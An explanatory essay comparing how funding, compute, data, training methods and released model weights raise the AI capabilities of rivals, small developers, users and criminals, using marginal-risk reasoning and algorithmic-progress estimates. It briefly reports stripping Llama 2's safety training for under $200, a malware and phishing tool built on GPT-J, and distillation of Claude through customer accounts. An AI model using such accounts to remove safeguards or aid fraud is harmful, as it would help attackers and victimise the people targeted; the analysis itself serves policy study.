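# Helping AI developers: do finished models or funding, data and know-how do more to raise other parties' capabilities?

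## What counts as help, and who the third parties are

Investors and donors give AI developers money, cloud firms rent them computing power, publishers sell them text, and researchers bring or publish methods. Others help after a model is trained, by building a usable tool around it or releasing it to the public. Any of this help can raise the capabilities of third parties, meaning anyone other than the developer that receives it, such as a rival developer, a state, a criminal group or an ordinary user. A natural guess is that help raises their capabilities less the further it is from a finished product.

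Suppose a donor gives an AI laboratory 10 million dollars, and another laboratory posts a trained model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, on a public website. What does each act do for someone with no tie to either laboratory?

The $10 million gift does nothing for the stranger that day, and it may do little for the laboratory. *The finances of AI*, a tracker run by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $10 million lasts a little over two hours. Epoch AI puts research computing at MiniMax, a much smaller Chinese developer, at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, so the same gift would have paid for almost three weeks of it. The stranger can use the posted weights the same afternoon if they have a machine that can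 run them.

### From money to a tool

Money buys compute (specialised chips, with the buildings and electricity that keep them running), data and staff. Training code then runs on the chips and processes the data to produce the weights, as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) describe in *Unbundling AI Openness*. Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, borrows a picture of the network as knobs wired together. The code feeds in an example along with the answer the network should give, measures how far off the network's answer is, and turns the knobs slightly to shrink the gap. The weights are the positions of the knobs after a vast number of these rounds.

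Training compute is the amount of arithmetic needed to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training Meta's Llama 3 took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Each chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the run would take about a month even if every chip worked at full speed throughout, which chips never do. The same paper cites estimates that training cost $50,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4.

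Research staff also account for a large share of development cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that share at 29 to 49%, including equity, for the models it broke down in detail, compared with 47 to 64% for computing hardware.

Know-how is harder to classify. It covers the methods and practical skill that make training or running a model cheaper or better, whether recorded in papers and code or held in people's heads. Developers gain it largely through experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs which produced released models took about 10% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, with 12% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax over slightly later periods. The rest went on trials at various scales, data generation and models that were never released.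 A competitor who learns which trials succeeded can skip many of them, and Denain and Wu suggest that it could then match the result for a fraction of the original cost. If so, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share on final runs. Their figures only partly support this, since MiniMax seems to do so but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's.

A model's weights do nothing on their own. To turn them into a tool, a developer adds code to run the model on suitable chips, standing instructions that set its tone and limits, an interface, and usually some safety filters. A finished model is one that can run as it stands, with or without that surrounding software.

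The 10 million dollars enters at the start of the chain. A gift of chips, a licensed archive or an engineer on loan enters one step later. A better training method improves the step that turns inputs into weights. Posting the weights, or building a coding assistant around them, comes at the end.

### How a gain reaches outsiders

Help to a developer can give it a better model, or the same model sooner, but third parties gain only if some of that benefit reaches them. A laboratory that trains a stronger model and keeps it for internal use has gained a great deal and so far passed on nothing. Third parties can also gain without any improvement to the developer's model, as happened in early 2023 when Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers case by case. The weights had leaked onto the open internet a week later, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*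 (Seger et al., 2023).

A finished model can reach outsiders in several ways. The developer can sell access to it, either in an app or through an API (application programming interface), where a customer's software sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. The developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Or someone can leak or steal the weights.

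Know-how spreads when researchers publish papers and when staff take their experience to new employers. Brammer notes that a technical paper helps most when its readers can apply the method but couldn't discover it alone, a range that earlier researchers called a "Goldilocks zone". The paper is useless to less able readers and redundant for more able ones. Denain and Wu add that know-how also spreads through rumours and through the discovery that something is possible, from which a competitor can learn where to put its effort.

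Distillation falls somewhere between the two. A student model trains on a teacher model's outputs and gains some of the teacher's abilities. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can do the same through an ordinary customer account, without seeing the teacher's weights or the methods behind them. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing this to Claude, and Denain and Wu report Anthropic's count of more than 13 million exchanges.

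A donor's money helps third parties only after it has passed through the whole chain and reached them by one of these routes. This is the intuition behind attenuation, the weakening of an input's effect on third parties as more steps separate it from a finished product. A published training method is an awkward case for this idea, since a rival can use the method directly, whether or not the developer that paid for the work ever finishes a model.

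### Degrees of access

Model releases are usually described as "open" or "closed", but these terms leave out many distinctions. Brammer distinguishes seven levels of openness. The lowest is a model that nobody outside the company can access, and the next is a model known only from a paper. The table gives the other five, limited to cases where a download includes the weights.

| What outsiders get | What they can do | What the developer can still do |
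|---|---|---|
| API access | Send requests and read the outputs | Filter, log and limit use, or cut it off |
| Research API | Also examine some components or details of training | The same |
| Weights, on application | Run and alter the model on their own machines | Vet applicants and set terms |
| Weights, for anyone | The same, without giving a name | Very little |
| Weights with training code and data | Also study and repeat the training | Very little |

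The largest step is from API access to weights. A developer can block API customers it finds misusing a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that once others have the weights, no one can recall the copies or make sure that all of them receive a safety update. Whoever holds the weights can also retrain the model. Brammer cites researchers who removed the safety training from a mid-sized version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

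Releasing code and data along with the weights matters less to someone who only wants to use the model than to someone who wants to learn how to make the next one. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) accordingly calls a model open if its weights are widely available, even when the developer keeps the code and data private. Many well-known "open" models are open only in this sense, and some come with conditions. Llama 2's licence, for example, barred using it to train other models.

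Someone who is allowed to download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running DeepSeek v3, a leading open-weight model at the time, on one's own premises required eight Nvidia H200 chips, which cost at least $256,000 before servers. DeepSeek's API charged at most 27 cents per million tokens read and $1.10 per million written for the same model (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). For most people, then, the API was the easier way to use it. Open-weight models become easier to use when other companies host them and rent out access, or when distilled versions reduce the hardware needed. The smaller distilled versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 could run on a personal computer.

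### Four kinds of third party

Who gains from a given piece of help depends on what they were missing, and four cases cover most of the ground.

A rival with a lot of compute trains its own large models, so another company's weights are of limited use to it unless they are better than what it already has. It may lack knowledge of what works, so a paper, a hired engineer or a large set of another model's outputs can help it more than the weights would.

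A small developer, such as a start-up or a university group, has the skill to train models but cannot afford a frontier training run. Released weights let it avoid that expense and adapt an existing model with far less data and compute than the original training took. There is no sharp division between small developers and big rivals. MiniMax trains and releases its own models, though its research computing budget was about a thirty-fifth of OpenAI's by Denain and Wu's figures.

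A skilled user can set up a downloaded model, fine-tune it (train it a little further on chosen examples), and write software around it, but does not train models from scratch.

A novice can do none of that and uses whatever interface is available, often relying on skilled users to provide one. Nobel and colleagues mention WormGPT, a system for writing malware and phishing emails, whose makers built it on the open model GPT-J. The raw weights would have been of little use to a petty fraudster, but a program that writes the email on request takes hardly any skill to use.

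States and criminal groups can fall under any of the four categories. A government with a national computing programme is comparable to a rival with a lot of compute, and a police department with two programmers is a skilled user.

### What they would have had anyway

Help to third parties counts only to the extent that it gives them something they would not otherwise have had. In the debate over open-weight models, this idea is called marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* describes high-level agreement that the right measure is how far a release raises or lowers a given risk relative to closed models and other technologies that people can already use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes from this that a release adds minimal risk if it repeats what is already cheap and easy to get.

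The natural baseline for weights is the open frontier, the best model whose weights anyone can download at the time. Releasing a weaker model gives third parties little, because they could already download a better one. Small models are an exception, since one that runs on a laptop may be well below the frontier and still be the best that a laptop owner has ever had. A release above the open frontier does add to what third parties can do, though perhaps not for long. On cyber tasks, the best open-weight model trails the best closed one by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so much of what a closed developer gives away early would probably have reached downloaders within the year.

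The same test applies to money. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, so another $10 million would probably not change what the company does. But the same sum given to a start-up about to close might make possible everything it goes on to build, including whatever rivals later copy from it.

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for applying the test, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024): specify the threat, establish the existing risk without open models, establish the existing defences, show evidence of the added risk, ask how hard that added risk is to defend against, and state the assumptions and uncertainties. When they looked at published work on the dangers of open models, they often found the evidence lacking. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk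 Management Framework* (2026) similarly says that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with what was already available.

The baseline also changes as training gets cheaper. Seger and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $4.6 million to train GPT-3 in 2020 (higher than the estimate above, so these figures are rough) and $450,000 for an equally capable model by September 2022. A small developer can therefore become able to afford such a model within a couple of years without anyone's help. A comparison on the day of release also leaves out later changes to the model, since further training may add skills or remove safeguards.

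The six steps leave another problem unsolved, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten laboratories in a row can each release a model slightly better than the last and truthfully say that it added very little, while the stranger ends up with a far more capable model than the one available at the start.

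## Why help should weaken with distance from a finished model, and when it should not

The argument for expecting help to weaken with distance from a finished model is that some of its effect can be lost at each step between a donor giving money and a stranger running the model. Weights on a public website are already past most of those steps.

The closest published version of this argument is about knowledge. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it. They consider whether those people would have got the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or from someone else (which they call counterfactual possession), and whether those people can absorb and apply it. Research ranges from work that contains everything a reader needs to act on it to work that is useless without a large investment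 in equipment and other knowledge. Both questions apply to money, chips and data with little change.

### What gets lost on the way

Developers need several inputs to train a model. Ten million dollars' worth of chips can't train one without data, code and people who know how to manage a large training run, so extra chips improve the model only to the extent that a shortage of chips was limiting it.

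An input may also replace something the developer would have obtained anyway. Suppose a developer wants to raise $500 million this year and can easily do so. If a donor gives it $10 million, it may sell $10 million less in shares. It then buys the same chips and its owners keep slightly more of the company, but its capabilities don't increase. If the investors it no longer needs put their $10 million into a different AI company, the donor has in effect funded that company.

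Finally, the result has to reach other parties through sale, release, copying or theft, and they may get only part of the gain, as API customers do.

Putting these together, the gain to third parties is roughly

(gain to the model if the input were fully effective) × (share that other shortages don't block) × (share the developer would not have had anyway) × (share that gets out)

Because the three shares multiply, moderate losses in each combine into a large one. For illustration, if each share were a half, one eighth of the effect would remain.

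Distance itself doesn't weaken help in this formula. An input at the start of the chain loses almost nothing if all three shares are close to one. Weights don't need to be combined with other inputs, and once someone has posted them, other parties can get them, but they must still be compared with what people could already download.

Researchers sometimes defend a risky publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this kind of replacement and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a reasonable way to handle ten small releases that add up to a large one, or ten donors who each reason that someone else would have paid. But it is a rule for making decisions, and it doesn't change how much any one release or gift added.

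### A worked example in days

A numerical example makes the sizes involved easier to judge, but it requires some strong assumptions. Suppose that capability depends only on effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and that effective compute at the frontier grows by the same factor, g, every year. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), puts the growth of frontier training compute at roughly fivefold a year and the gain from better methods at about threefold, which together give g = 15. Suppose also that a developer's compute rises in proportion to its budget, and that the third party has the hardware to run any model it downloads.

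Help that multiplies someone's effective compute by k is then worth the time the frontier takes to grow by k. Growth over t years is g^t, and solving g^t = k gives

t = ln k / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 15 is about 2.71.

A gift of d dollars to a developer with a budget of B multiplies its compute by 1 + d/B. If the gift is $10 million and the budget is $10 billion, that factor is 1.001, which moves the developer ahead by about three hours. A method that cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of m moves anyone who can use it ahead by ln m / ln g, or about 93 days for m = 2. Receiving the weights of a developer with r times one's own effective compute moves the recipient ahead by ln r / ln g. For a small developer with a ten-thousandth of the leader's compute, receiving the leader's weights is a gain of about 3.4 years.

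| Help | Factor k | Advance | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million on a budget of $10 billion | 1.001 | 3 hours | The recipient |
| $10 million on a budget of $100 million | 1.1 | 13 days | The recipient |
| $10 million on a budget of $10 million | 2 | 93 days | The recipient |
| A method that halves compute needs | 2 | 93 days | Anyone who learns it and has compute |
| Weights from a developer with twice one's compute | 2 | 93 days | Anyone in that position who can run them |
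| Weights from a developer with 10,000 times one's compute | 10,000 | 3.4 years | Anyone in that position who can run them |

The last column matters as much as the advance. A developer can spend a dollar only once, while any number of people can copy a method or a file. The recipient of the gift gains the three hours. If only an eighth of that reaches outsiders, they gain about 24 minutes.

At first, weights help more than a method whenever r is larger than m. For a start-up with a ten-thousandth of the leader's compute, no plausible single method would help nearly as much as the leader's weights. A rival with half the leader's compute would gain equally from the weights or from a method that halves its compute needs. Money matches a method only when d/B equals m − 1, so a gift has to be as large as the recipient's whole budget to match a method that halves compute needs. None of these comparisons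 depends on g, because every advance is divided by ln g. If g were 10 instead of 15, all the times would be about 18% longer and their order would stay the same.

The 3.4 years measure progress at the frontier, and a small developer progresses more slowly. If its budget never grows, it gains only from cheaper hardware and better methods. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) puts these gains at factors of 1.4 and 2.8 a year, or about 3.9 combined. At that rate, the small developer would have to wait 6.7 years before it could train the model it can download today.

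It is also worth translating the advances into a measure of how well a model works. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson use a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs, in which

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is compute and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. In this formula, the loss stays above 1.7 however much compute is used. Halving compute needs lowers the part of the loss above 1.7 by only about 10%. Using ten thousand times the compute lowers it by 76%, and the $10 million gift lowers it by less than 0.02%. The order of the three is the same, but 93 days of progress is a small improvement on this measure.

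### Why one method is worth more to some developers than to others

The example treats m as a single number, which is a common simplification. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for instance, models capability as a straight line in the logarithm of training compute and assumes that better methods raise the whole line by the same amount. It also considers the possibility that better methods make the line steeper, in which case a developer with more compute gains more from the same idea.

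Some experimental evidence supports the steeper line. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at a range of sizes, using both the LSTM, which was the standard design until about 2017, and the transformer, which largely replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets, they estimated that even an early transformer recipe had a 352-fold compute advantage over the LSTM.

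In the units of the worked example, switching designs was worth about nine months at the easy target, 15 months at the harder one and more than two years at the scale of 2023. The last figure is the least reliable, because the experiments stopped at models with 29 million weights and the result is sensitive to the slope of the fitted line. Most of the other innovations the team tested had smaller effects, typically saving less than a factor of two each, and as a group they showed almost no change with scale. So a small developer probably gets the full benefit of the ordinary improvements but much less of the benefit of the rare large ones.

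*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents an illustrative model of a more extreme version, in which better methods raise capability only while training compute stays ahead of them. A developer whose compute stops growing eventually gains nothing from any further method. The paper also suggests that the evidence may reflect a less fixed dependence on scale. Researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were working at ever larger scale, and with flat budgets they might have looked for different ones.

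Some methods help smaller developers more than larger ones. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists among its limitations that better methods may cut the cost of existing capabilities faster than they extend the frontier, and gives distillation as an example. Distillation is very useful to someone with a single machine, but less useful for training a model better than any that exists.

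### Using a model and building the next one

The head start from weights begins to shrink on the day of release, because the file stays the same while everyone's training improves. If the holder's own effective compute grows at the same rate as the frontier, then t years after release the weights are ln r / ln g − t years ahead of what the holder could train. With r = 2, this lead is gone after 93 days. A method multiplies the effective compute of every later model too, so its lead stays at 93 days for as long as the method is worth using and the holder would not have found it anyway.

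Weights can therefore help more than the method at first but less later. With r = 10, weights give an initial lead of about 310 days, but after about 217 days they help less than the method. With r = 10,000, this happens only after a little more than three years. A developer can keep people who download its weights well ahead by posting new ones every few months, but they then depend on its willingness to continue.

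Brass-Gershovich and colleagues draw the same contrast in their discussion of theft. Someone who steals weights can immediately run and fine-tune the model without doing any research of their own. A stolen training method gives the thief nothing to run, but they can apply it to one generation of models after another and adapt it to their own machines. In this sense they have gained part of the capacity to build frontier models. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained the core of this technique before its inventors published it could have made every language model they later trained far more useful.

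A training recipe, however, is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. RAND's researchers add that a thief without these could still sell it to someone who has them, or use it to fill one specific gap. The value of know-how therefore varies much more between recipients than the value of weights does.

Shevlane and Dafoe reached a similar conclusion by considering the parts of a publication separately. They expect a strong scientific idea to matter most to highly capable readers. They expect the code to matter most to less capable readers, since the best readers could rewrite it from the paper, and the weights to matter most to people who cannot pay for the training.

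Methods also go out of date. The RAND report calls this shelf life and separates two causes: someone may find a better technique, or others may discover the same one. Some advantages last only weeks. If a rival was six weeks from finding a trick, publishing it gives the rival a 93-day advance in capability for those six weeks, but no advantage after that. What money buys also loses value, since chips wear out and newer models replace older ones.

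Two cases blur the line between using a model and building one. The first involves techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in steps). Many of these cost little and need no large cluster. RAND's researchers note that small teams or even individuals could use them to strengthen models that anyone can download. Once good open weights exist, a lack of compute is largely no longer a barrier to using this kind of know-how. The weights and the methods are then more valuable together than apart, and each new open-weight release lets more people use the next low-cost method.

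The other case is a model that does AI research. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post described in its own text as hastily written, Banerjee argues that stolen weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how to make one, and thinks they are worth little when open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. The exception is an unreleased model that greatly speeds up research. A country that stole a system able to multiply its AI research fivefold would also have stolen help with every later model. The post gives no data, but the point holds if such a system exists. Its weights would be both a finished product and an input, and they would not lose value with age in the way the formula assumes, at least while their holder could keep using them to develop better models.

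### Who moves ahead when methods spread

If a researcher publishes a method that halves compute needs, the leading developers can read it too. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) worked out what this implies in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, using data as the scarce input. They model performance as a function f(d) of the amount of data d, and assume that more data always helps but has diminishing returns beyond some point. Improved data efficiency can then work like adding a fixed amount of data, f(d + c), or like multiplying the data, f(a × d).

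This is the same as the difference between a gift, which adds a fixed amount, and a method, which multiplies what someone already has. The fixed amount matters a lot to someone who has little and almost not at all to someone who has a great deal, while the method helps both in proportion to what they have.

Tucker and colleagues find that improved data efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less data, so more people can reach it, which is the reason to expect small firms to catch up. They may not catch up, however, because of the performance effect, which is that a given amount of data yields better performance, so those who already had the most data can go further.

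*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) applied the same reasoning to compute. Hardware prices determine how much compute an investment buys, and methods determine how much performance that compute yields. Prices have fallen and methods have improved. Training a model to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

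Pilz and colleagues then imagine a large investor, a middling company and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some new capability. As training gets more efficient, the large investor reaches it first. With further improvements the company reaches it too, and later the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to something better, and it keeps getting new capabilities before the others do.

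In the worked example, where m is the same for everyone, a published method with m = 2 moves leader and follower forward by 93 days each, so the gap between them, measured in years of progress, does not change. Whether the method helps the follower depends on what the follower wants. A rival trying to win customers from the leader is no closer to catching up, but someone who needs a fixed level of capability, such as a criminal group that wants a model good enough for a particular fraud, can train it sooner. If that group has a fixed budget and its effective compute grows by a factor of 3.9 a year, it can train the model about six months sooner.

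Several authors have disputed whether the gap persists. In *Meek Models*, Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer whose budget never increases with a leader whose investment grows about 3.6-fold every year. The leader pulls away at first. But each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last, while cheaper hardware and better methods keep improving both developers' models, so the gap peaks and then closes. For a budget like that of GPT-2, which was at the frontier in 2019, their model puts the peak in the early to mid-2020s. With an older scaling law and a starting budget of $1,000, the peak comes later, about ten years after the start. Gundlach and colleagues are less sure that this holds for models that learn from their own generated data or by reinforcement learning, since such models may go beyond imitating human text.

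Their data give the theory limited support. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the best model available at 50 cents to a dollar per million tokens closed in on the best model at any price. A comparison by number of weights was inconclusive. The test's maximum score of 100% matters a great deal here, because the best model has less room to improve as it nears that limit.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which all three of the earlier paper's authors co-wrote, proves that whether the two developers converge depends on the measure of performance. On any measure with an upper limit, they must eventually converge, because both approach the limit. On a measure without one, they converge only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, given some conditions on how smoothly it grows. Almost no measure people care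 about grows that slowly. Years of progress, the unit of the worked example, rise with the logarithm of compute, so on this measure a leader whose effective compute grows faster than a follower's pulls further ahead every year.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers. One checks an AI system's code at regular intervals and wants each piece to be correct. That engineer will eventually notice little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one, because neither can be right more than 100% of the time. The other wants the system to work unaided for as long as possible, and there is no upper limit on how long a task can be. Tucker and colleagues had made a related point about reliability. Raising a system's success rate by less than one percentage point, from 99% to 99.9%, raises the expected number of tasks before the first failure from 99 to 999.

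So convergence in test scores is weak evidence that followers have caught up in ways that matter to a rival. It is better evidence for tasks where performance has a natural limit. For example, a fraudster who can get convincing phishing emails from a cheap model may not need the leader's better one.

The picture of leader and followers advancing together also depends on three assumptions that Pilz and colleagues relax. The first is that investment stays constant, but companies increased it thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the top. The second is that everyone learns of new methods at the same time. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023, so leaders may now use an idea for some time before anyone else does. Rising investment and greater secrecy both widen the lead. The third assumption is that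 people can use only the models they train themselves. Relaxing it narrows the lead, because when a leader releases its weights, individuals can use the new capability without waiting for training costs to fall.

### Where the formulas break down

The formula's result for a gift depends heavily on the recipient's budget. Ten million dollars moves a developer with $1 million ahead by about 324 days, and as the budget approaches zero, ln(1 + d/B) grows without limit. An infinite effect is unrealistic, but for a founder with no other backer, the gift does decide whether there will be a developer at all. Everything the company later builds then counts as an effect of the gift, including the methods it publishes and the staff it trains. The discount for replacement still applies, because a founder who would have found another investor next month has gained only a month. A donor can seldom tell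 whether a founder would have found another investor.

A second failure comes from treating compute as the only input that matters. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. When it is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and more of one can fairly easily make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below one, they are complements, and the scarcer input increasingly limits the result. At zero, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, as in a recipe where doubling the flour makes no more cakes without more eggs.

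*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that the tasks of AI research are complements, with an elasticity between zero and one, and discusses the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments limits the value of everything else. If so, ten more researchers would achieve little at a laboratory without spare chips, while spare chips could make its existing researchers much more productive. In the limiting case, adding other inputs achieves nothing until more of the scarcest one arrives and allows them to be used.

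The evidence on how strongly this applies is poor. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour. The estimate is 2.58 when compute is measured in the ordinary way, which would make the two good substitutes. It is −0.10 when compute is measured by the number of frontier-scale experiments it could run. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but with a standard error of at least 0.18 the estimate is best read as close to zero, which would make the two strong complements. Data from the same companies thus support opposite conclusions. The paper also warns that it makes simplifying assumptions and that cause and effect may run in both directions.

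The choice between the two estimates depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the models. The comparison of LSTMs and transformers gives some reason to think they do. Gundlach and colleagues observe in their study of where progress came from that an innovation whose benefit grows with scale can look modest in a small trial, so researchers may not recognise it without a lot of compute. That makes the lower estimate harder to dismiss, although it doesn't show that every useful experiment has to be large.

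Funding, data and know-how are complements, so how much each one helps depends on what the recipient already has. This affects how those inputs rank more than it affects where finished weights rank. Consider a state that has built a large data centre but has nobody who has ever run a big training job. Another $10 million would do nothing for it, while two experienced engineers might put the whole data centre to use. For a university group with good ideas but no chips, the same $10 million could make possible work that no amount of advice would. Money has the advantage that it can buy whichever input is missing, if someone will sell it. Developers can rent compute by the hour, but skill that only a few dozen people have is harder to buy, particularly for a buyer they would refuse to work for. Finished weights avoid this problem for anyone who only wants to use the model, because the developer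 has already combined the inputs.

The last exception is a recipient that publishes everything, so that the share that gets out is close to one and only the other two discounts apply. Suppose the donor gives $10 million to a non-profit laboratory that has a budget of $10 million, could not have raised the money elsewhere, and releases its weights, code and data as soon as each model is ready. The laboratory's effective compute doubles. If its models set the open frontier, everyone who downloads them moves ahead by 93 days, and other developers can study how the models were made. The same sum given to a closed developer with a budget of $10 billion advances that one company by three hours. The two gifts are equally far from a finished model, but the first produces an advance roughly 700 times as long. If the laboratory's models still trail the open frontier after the gift, however, most downloaders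 gain nothing from the weights, and the gift benefits only those who can learn from the code and data.

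## What accounting studies say money, data and methods contribute

The worked example assumed that better methods yield about a threefold gain each year. That figure comes from a kind of accounting that economists apply to whole countries. They estimate how much of a country's growth its labour and capital explain, and attribute the rest to technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes researchers doing the same for AI. They estimate how much models should have improved from extra training compute alone, and attribute the rest to better methods.

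"The rest" includes new model designs, cleaner data, good engineering and errors in the estimates. These studies also measure only what the models' developers gained. They don't trace any gain from a developer to a rival or user, so they provide only indirect evidence about third parties.

### Fitting a curve to past models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on a few long-standing collections of test text. They started from a scaling law

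L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, E is a floor that no model can get below, and the other letters are constants. This law has no place for the date, so they added one. They multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication. A model from 2022 then counts as if it were larger, and had read more text, than a model of the same size from 2017. The growth rates that best match the 231 results show how fast the compute needed for a fixed loss has fallen, because training compute is about 6 × N × D.

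The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). This means it fell 2.7-fold each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Growth in the amount of compute used contributed even more to performance over the same period.

Compute increased over time, so it is hard to separate the effect of compute from the effect of date. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, one of the paper's two lead authors, admits in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this is clearly false. He reports a calculation by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

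### Why later estimates are higher

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho also led, covers newer models. Any single test soon becomes too easy to tell new models apart, so his team combined 38 tests into one capability score for each of 179 models. To estimate how much capability extra compute adds when nothing else changes, they used Meta's LLaMA models, because each generation has several sizes that share a training recipe. Using the average effect across three generations, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold fall, though, and Llama 3.1 alone a twentyfold one. The full range runs from no progress to a factor of 50.

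For third parties, the most relevant measure is how quickly followers can match what a leader has already done. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates this for 2023 to 2025. For each of several test scores, it draws a line through the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. The median line implies that the compute needed falls 16-fold each year, and a weighted average of the lines implies a 57-fold fall. Followers can move faster than leaders because they know the goal is attainable and can train on text from stronger models.

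Some of those lines are based on very few models. The implied fall was twofold a year at one score and about 30,000-fold at another. A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* blamed two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used an unusual amount of compute for their performance. The critic withdrew the claim when a new calculation without them still gave an average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold. Other objections remained, including that developers may tune later models to the tests and that reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use. Even so, the critic forecast that, within a year of one DeepSeek model's release, some model would roughly match its score with about a thirteenth of the compute.

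Prices provide a check that doesn't depend on guesses about training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year in the price of a fixed capability, though cheaper hardware and pricing decisions account for part of that. For open-weight models, it reports a fall of 3.2-fold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, based on work by Gundlach and co-authors. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares a similar price-based figure with the eight-month halving time and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The three agree well, but the cost of running a model can fall at a different rate from the cost of training one.

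| Estimate | What it tracks | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Main training stage, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Price of running open-weight models | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models at the capability frontier | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | All stages of training, Ho's best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 |
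| MIRI | Followers matching an earlier score, overall guess | 20 | 2 to 200 |

Much of the spread comes from what each estimate includes. The lowest training estimate leaves out everything developers do after the main stage, such as teaching a model to reason at length, while the highest includes that work and distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. The catch-up figures therefore count as "better methods" some gains a follower can get only from somebody else's finished model.

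### Whether a small developer gets the same gain

The rate that Ho and colleagues found implies a compute saving of about 22,000-fold by 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this saving by replacing the parts of a small transformer one at a time with older versions. All the changes they tested, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, together reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9. Adding published estimates for three changes they didn't test (mixture-of-experts designs, better datasets and better ways of splitting text into tokens) brought the total to 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unaccounted for.

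Their explanation is that the largest savings grow with scale, as in the comparison of LSTMs and transformers described earlier. When they extended the trends to 2023 training budgets, the total rose to 3,360-fold. The transformer and a correction published in 2022 made up 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. The correction, which was worth a factor of 3.7, was to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text.

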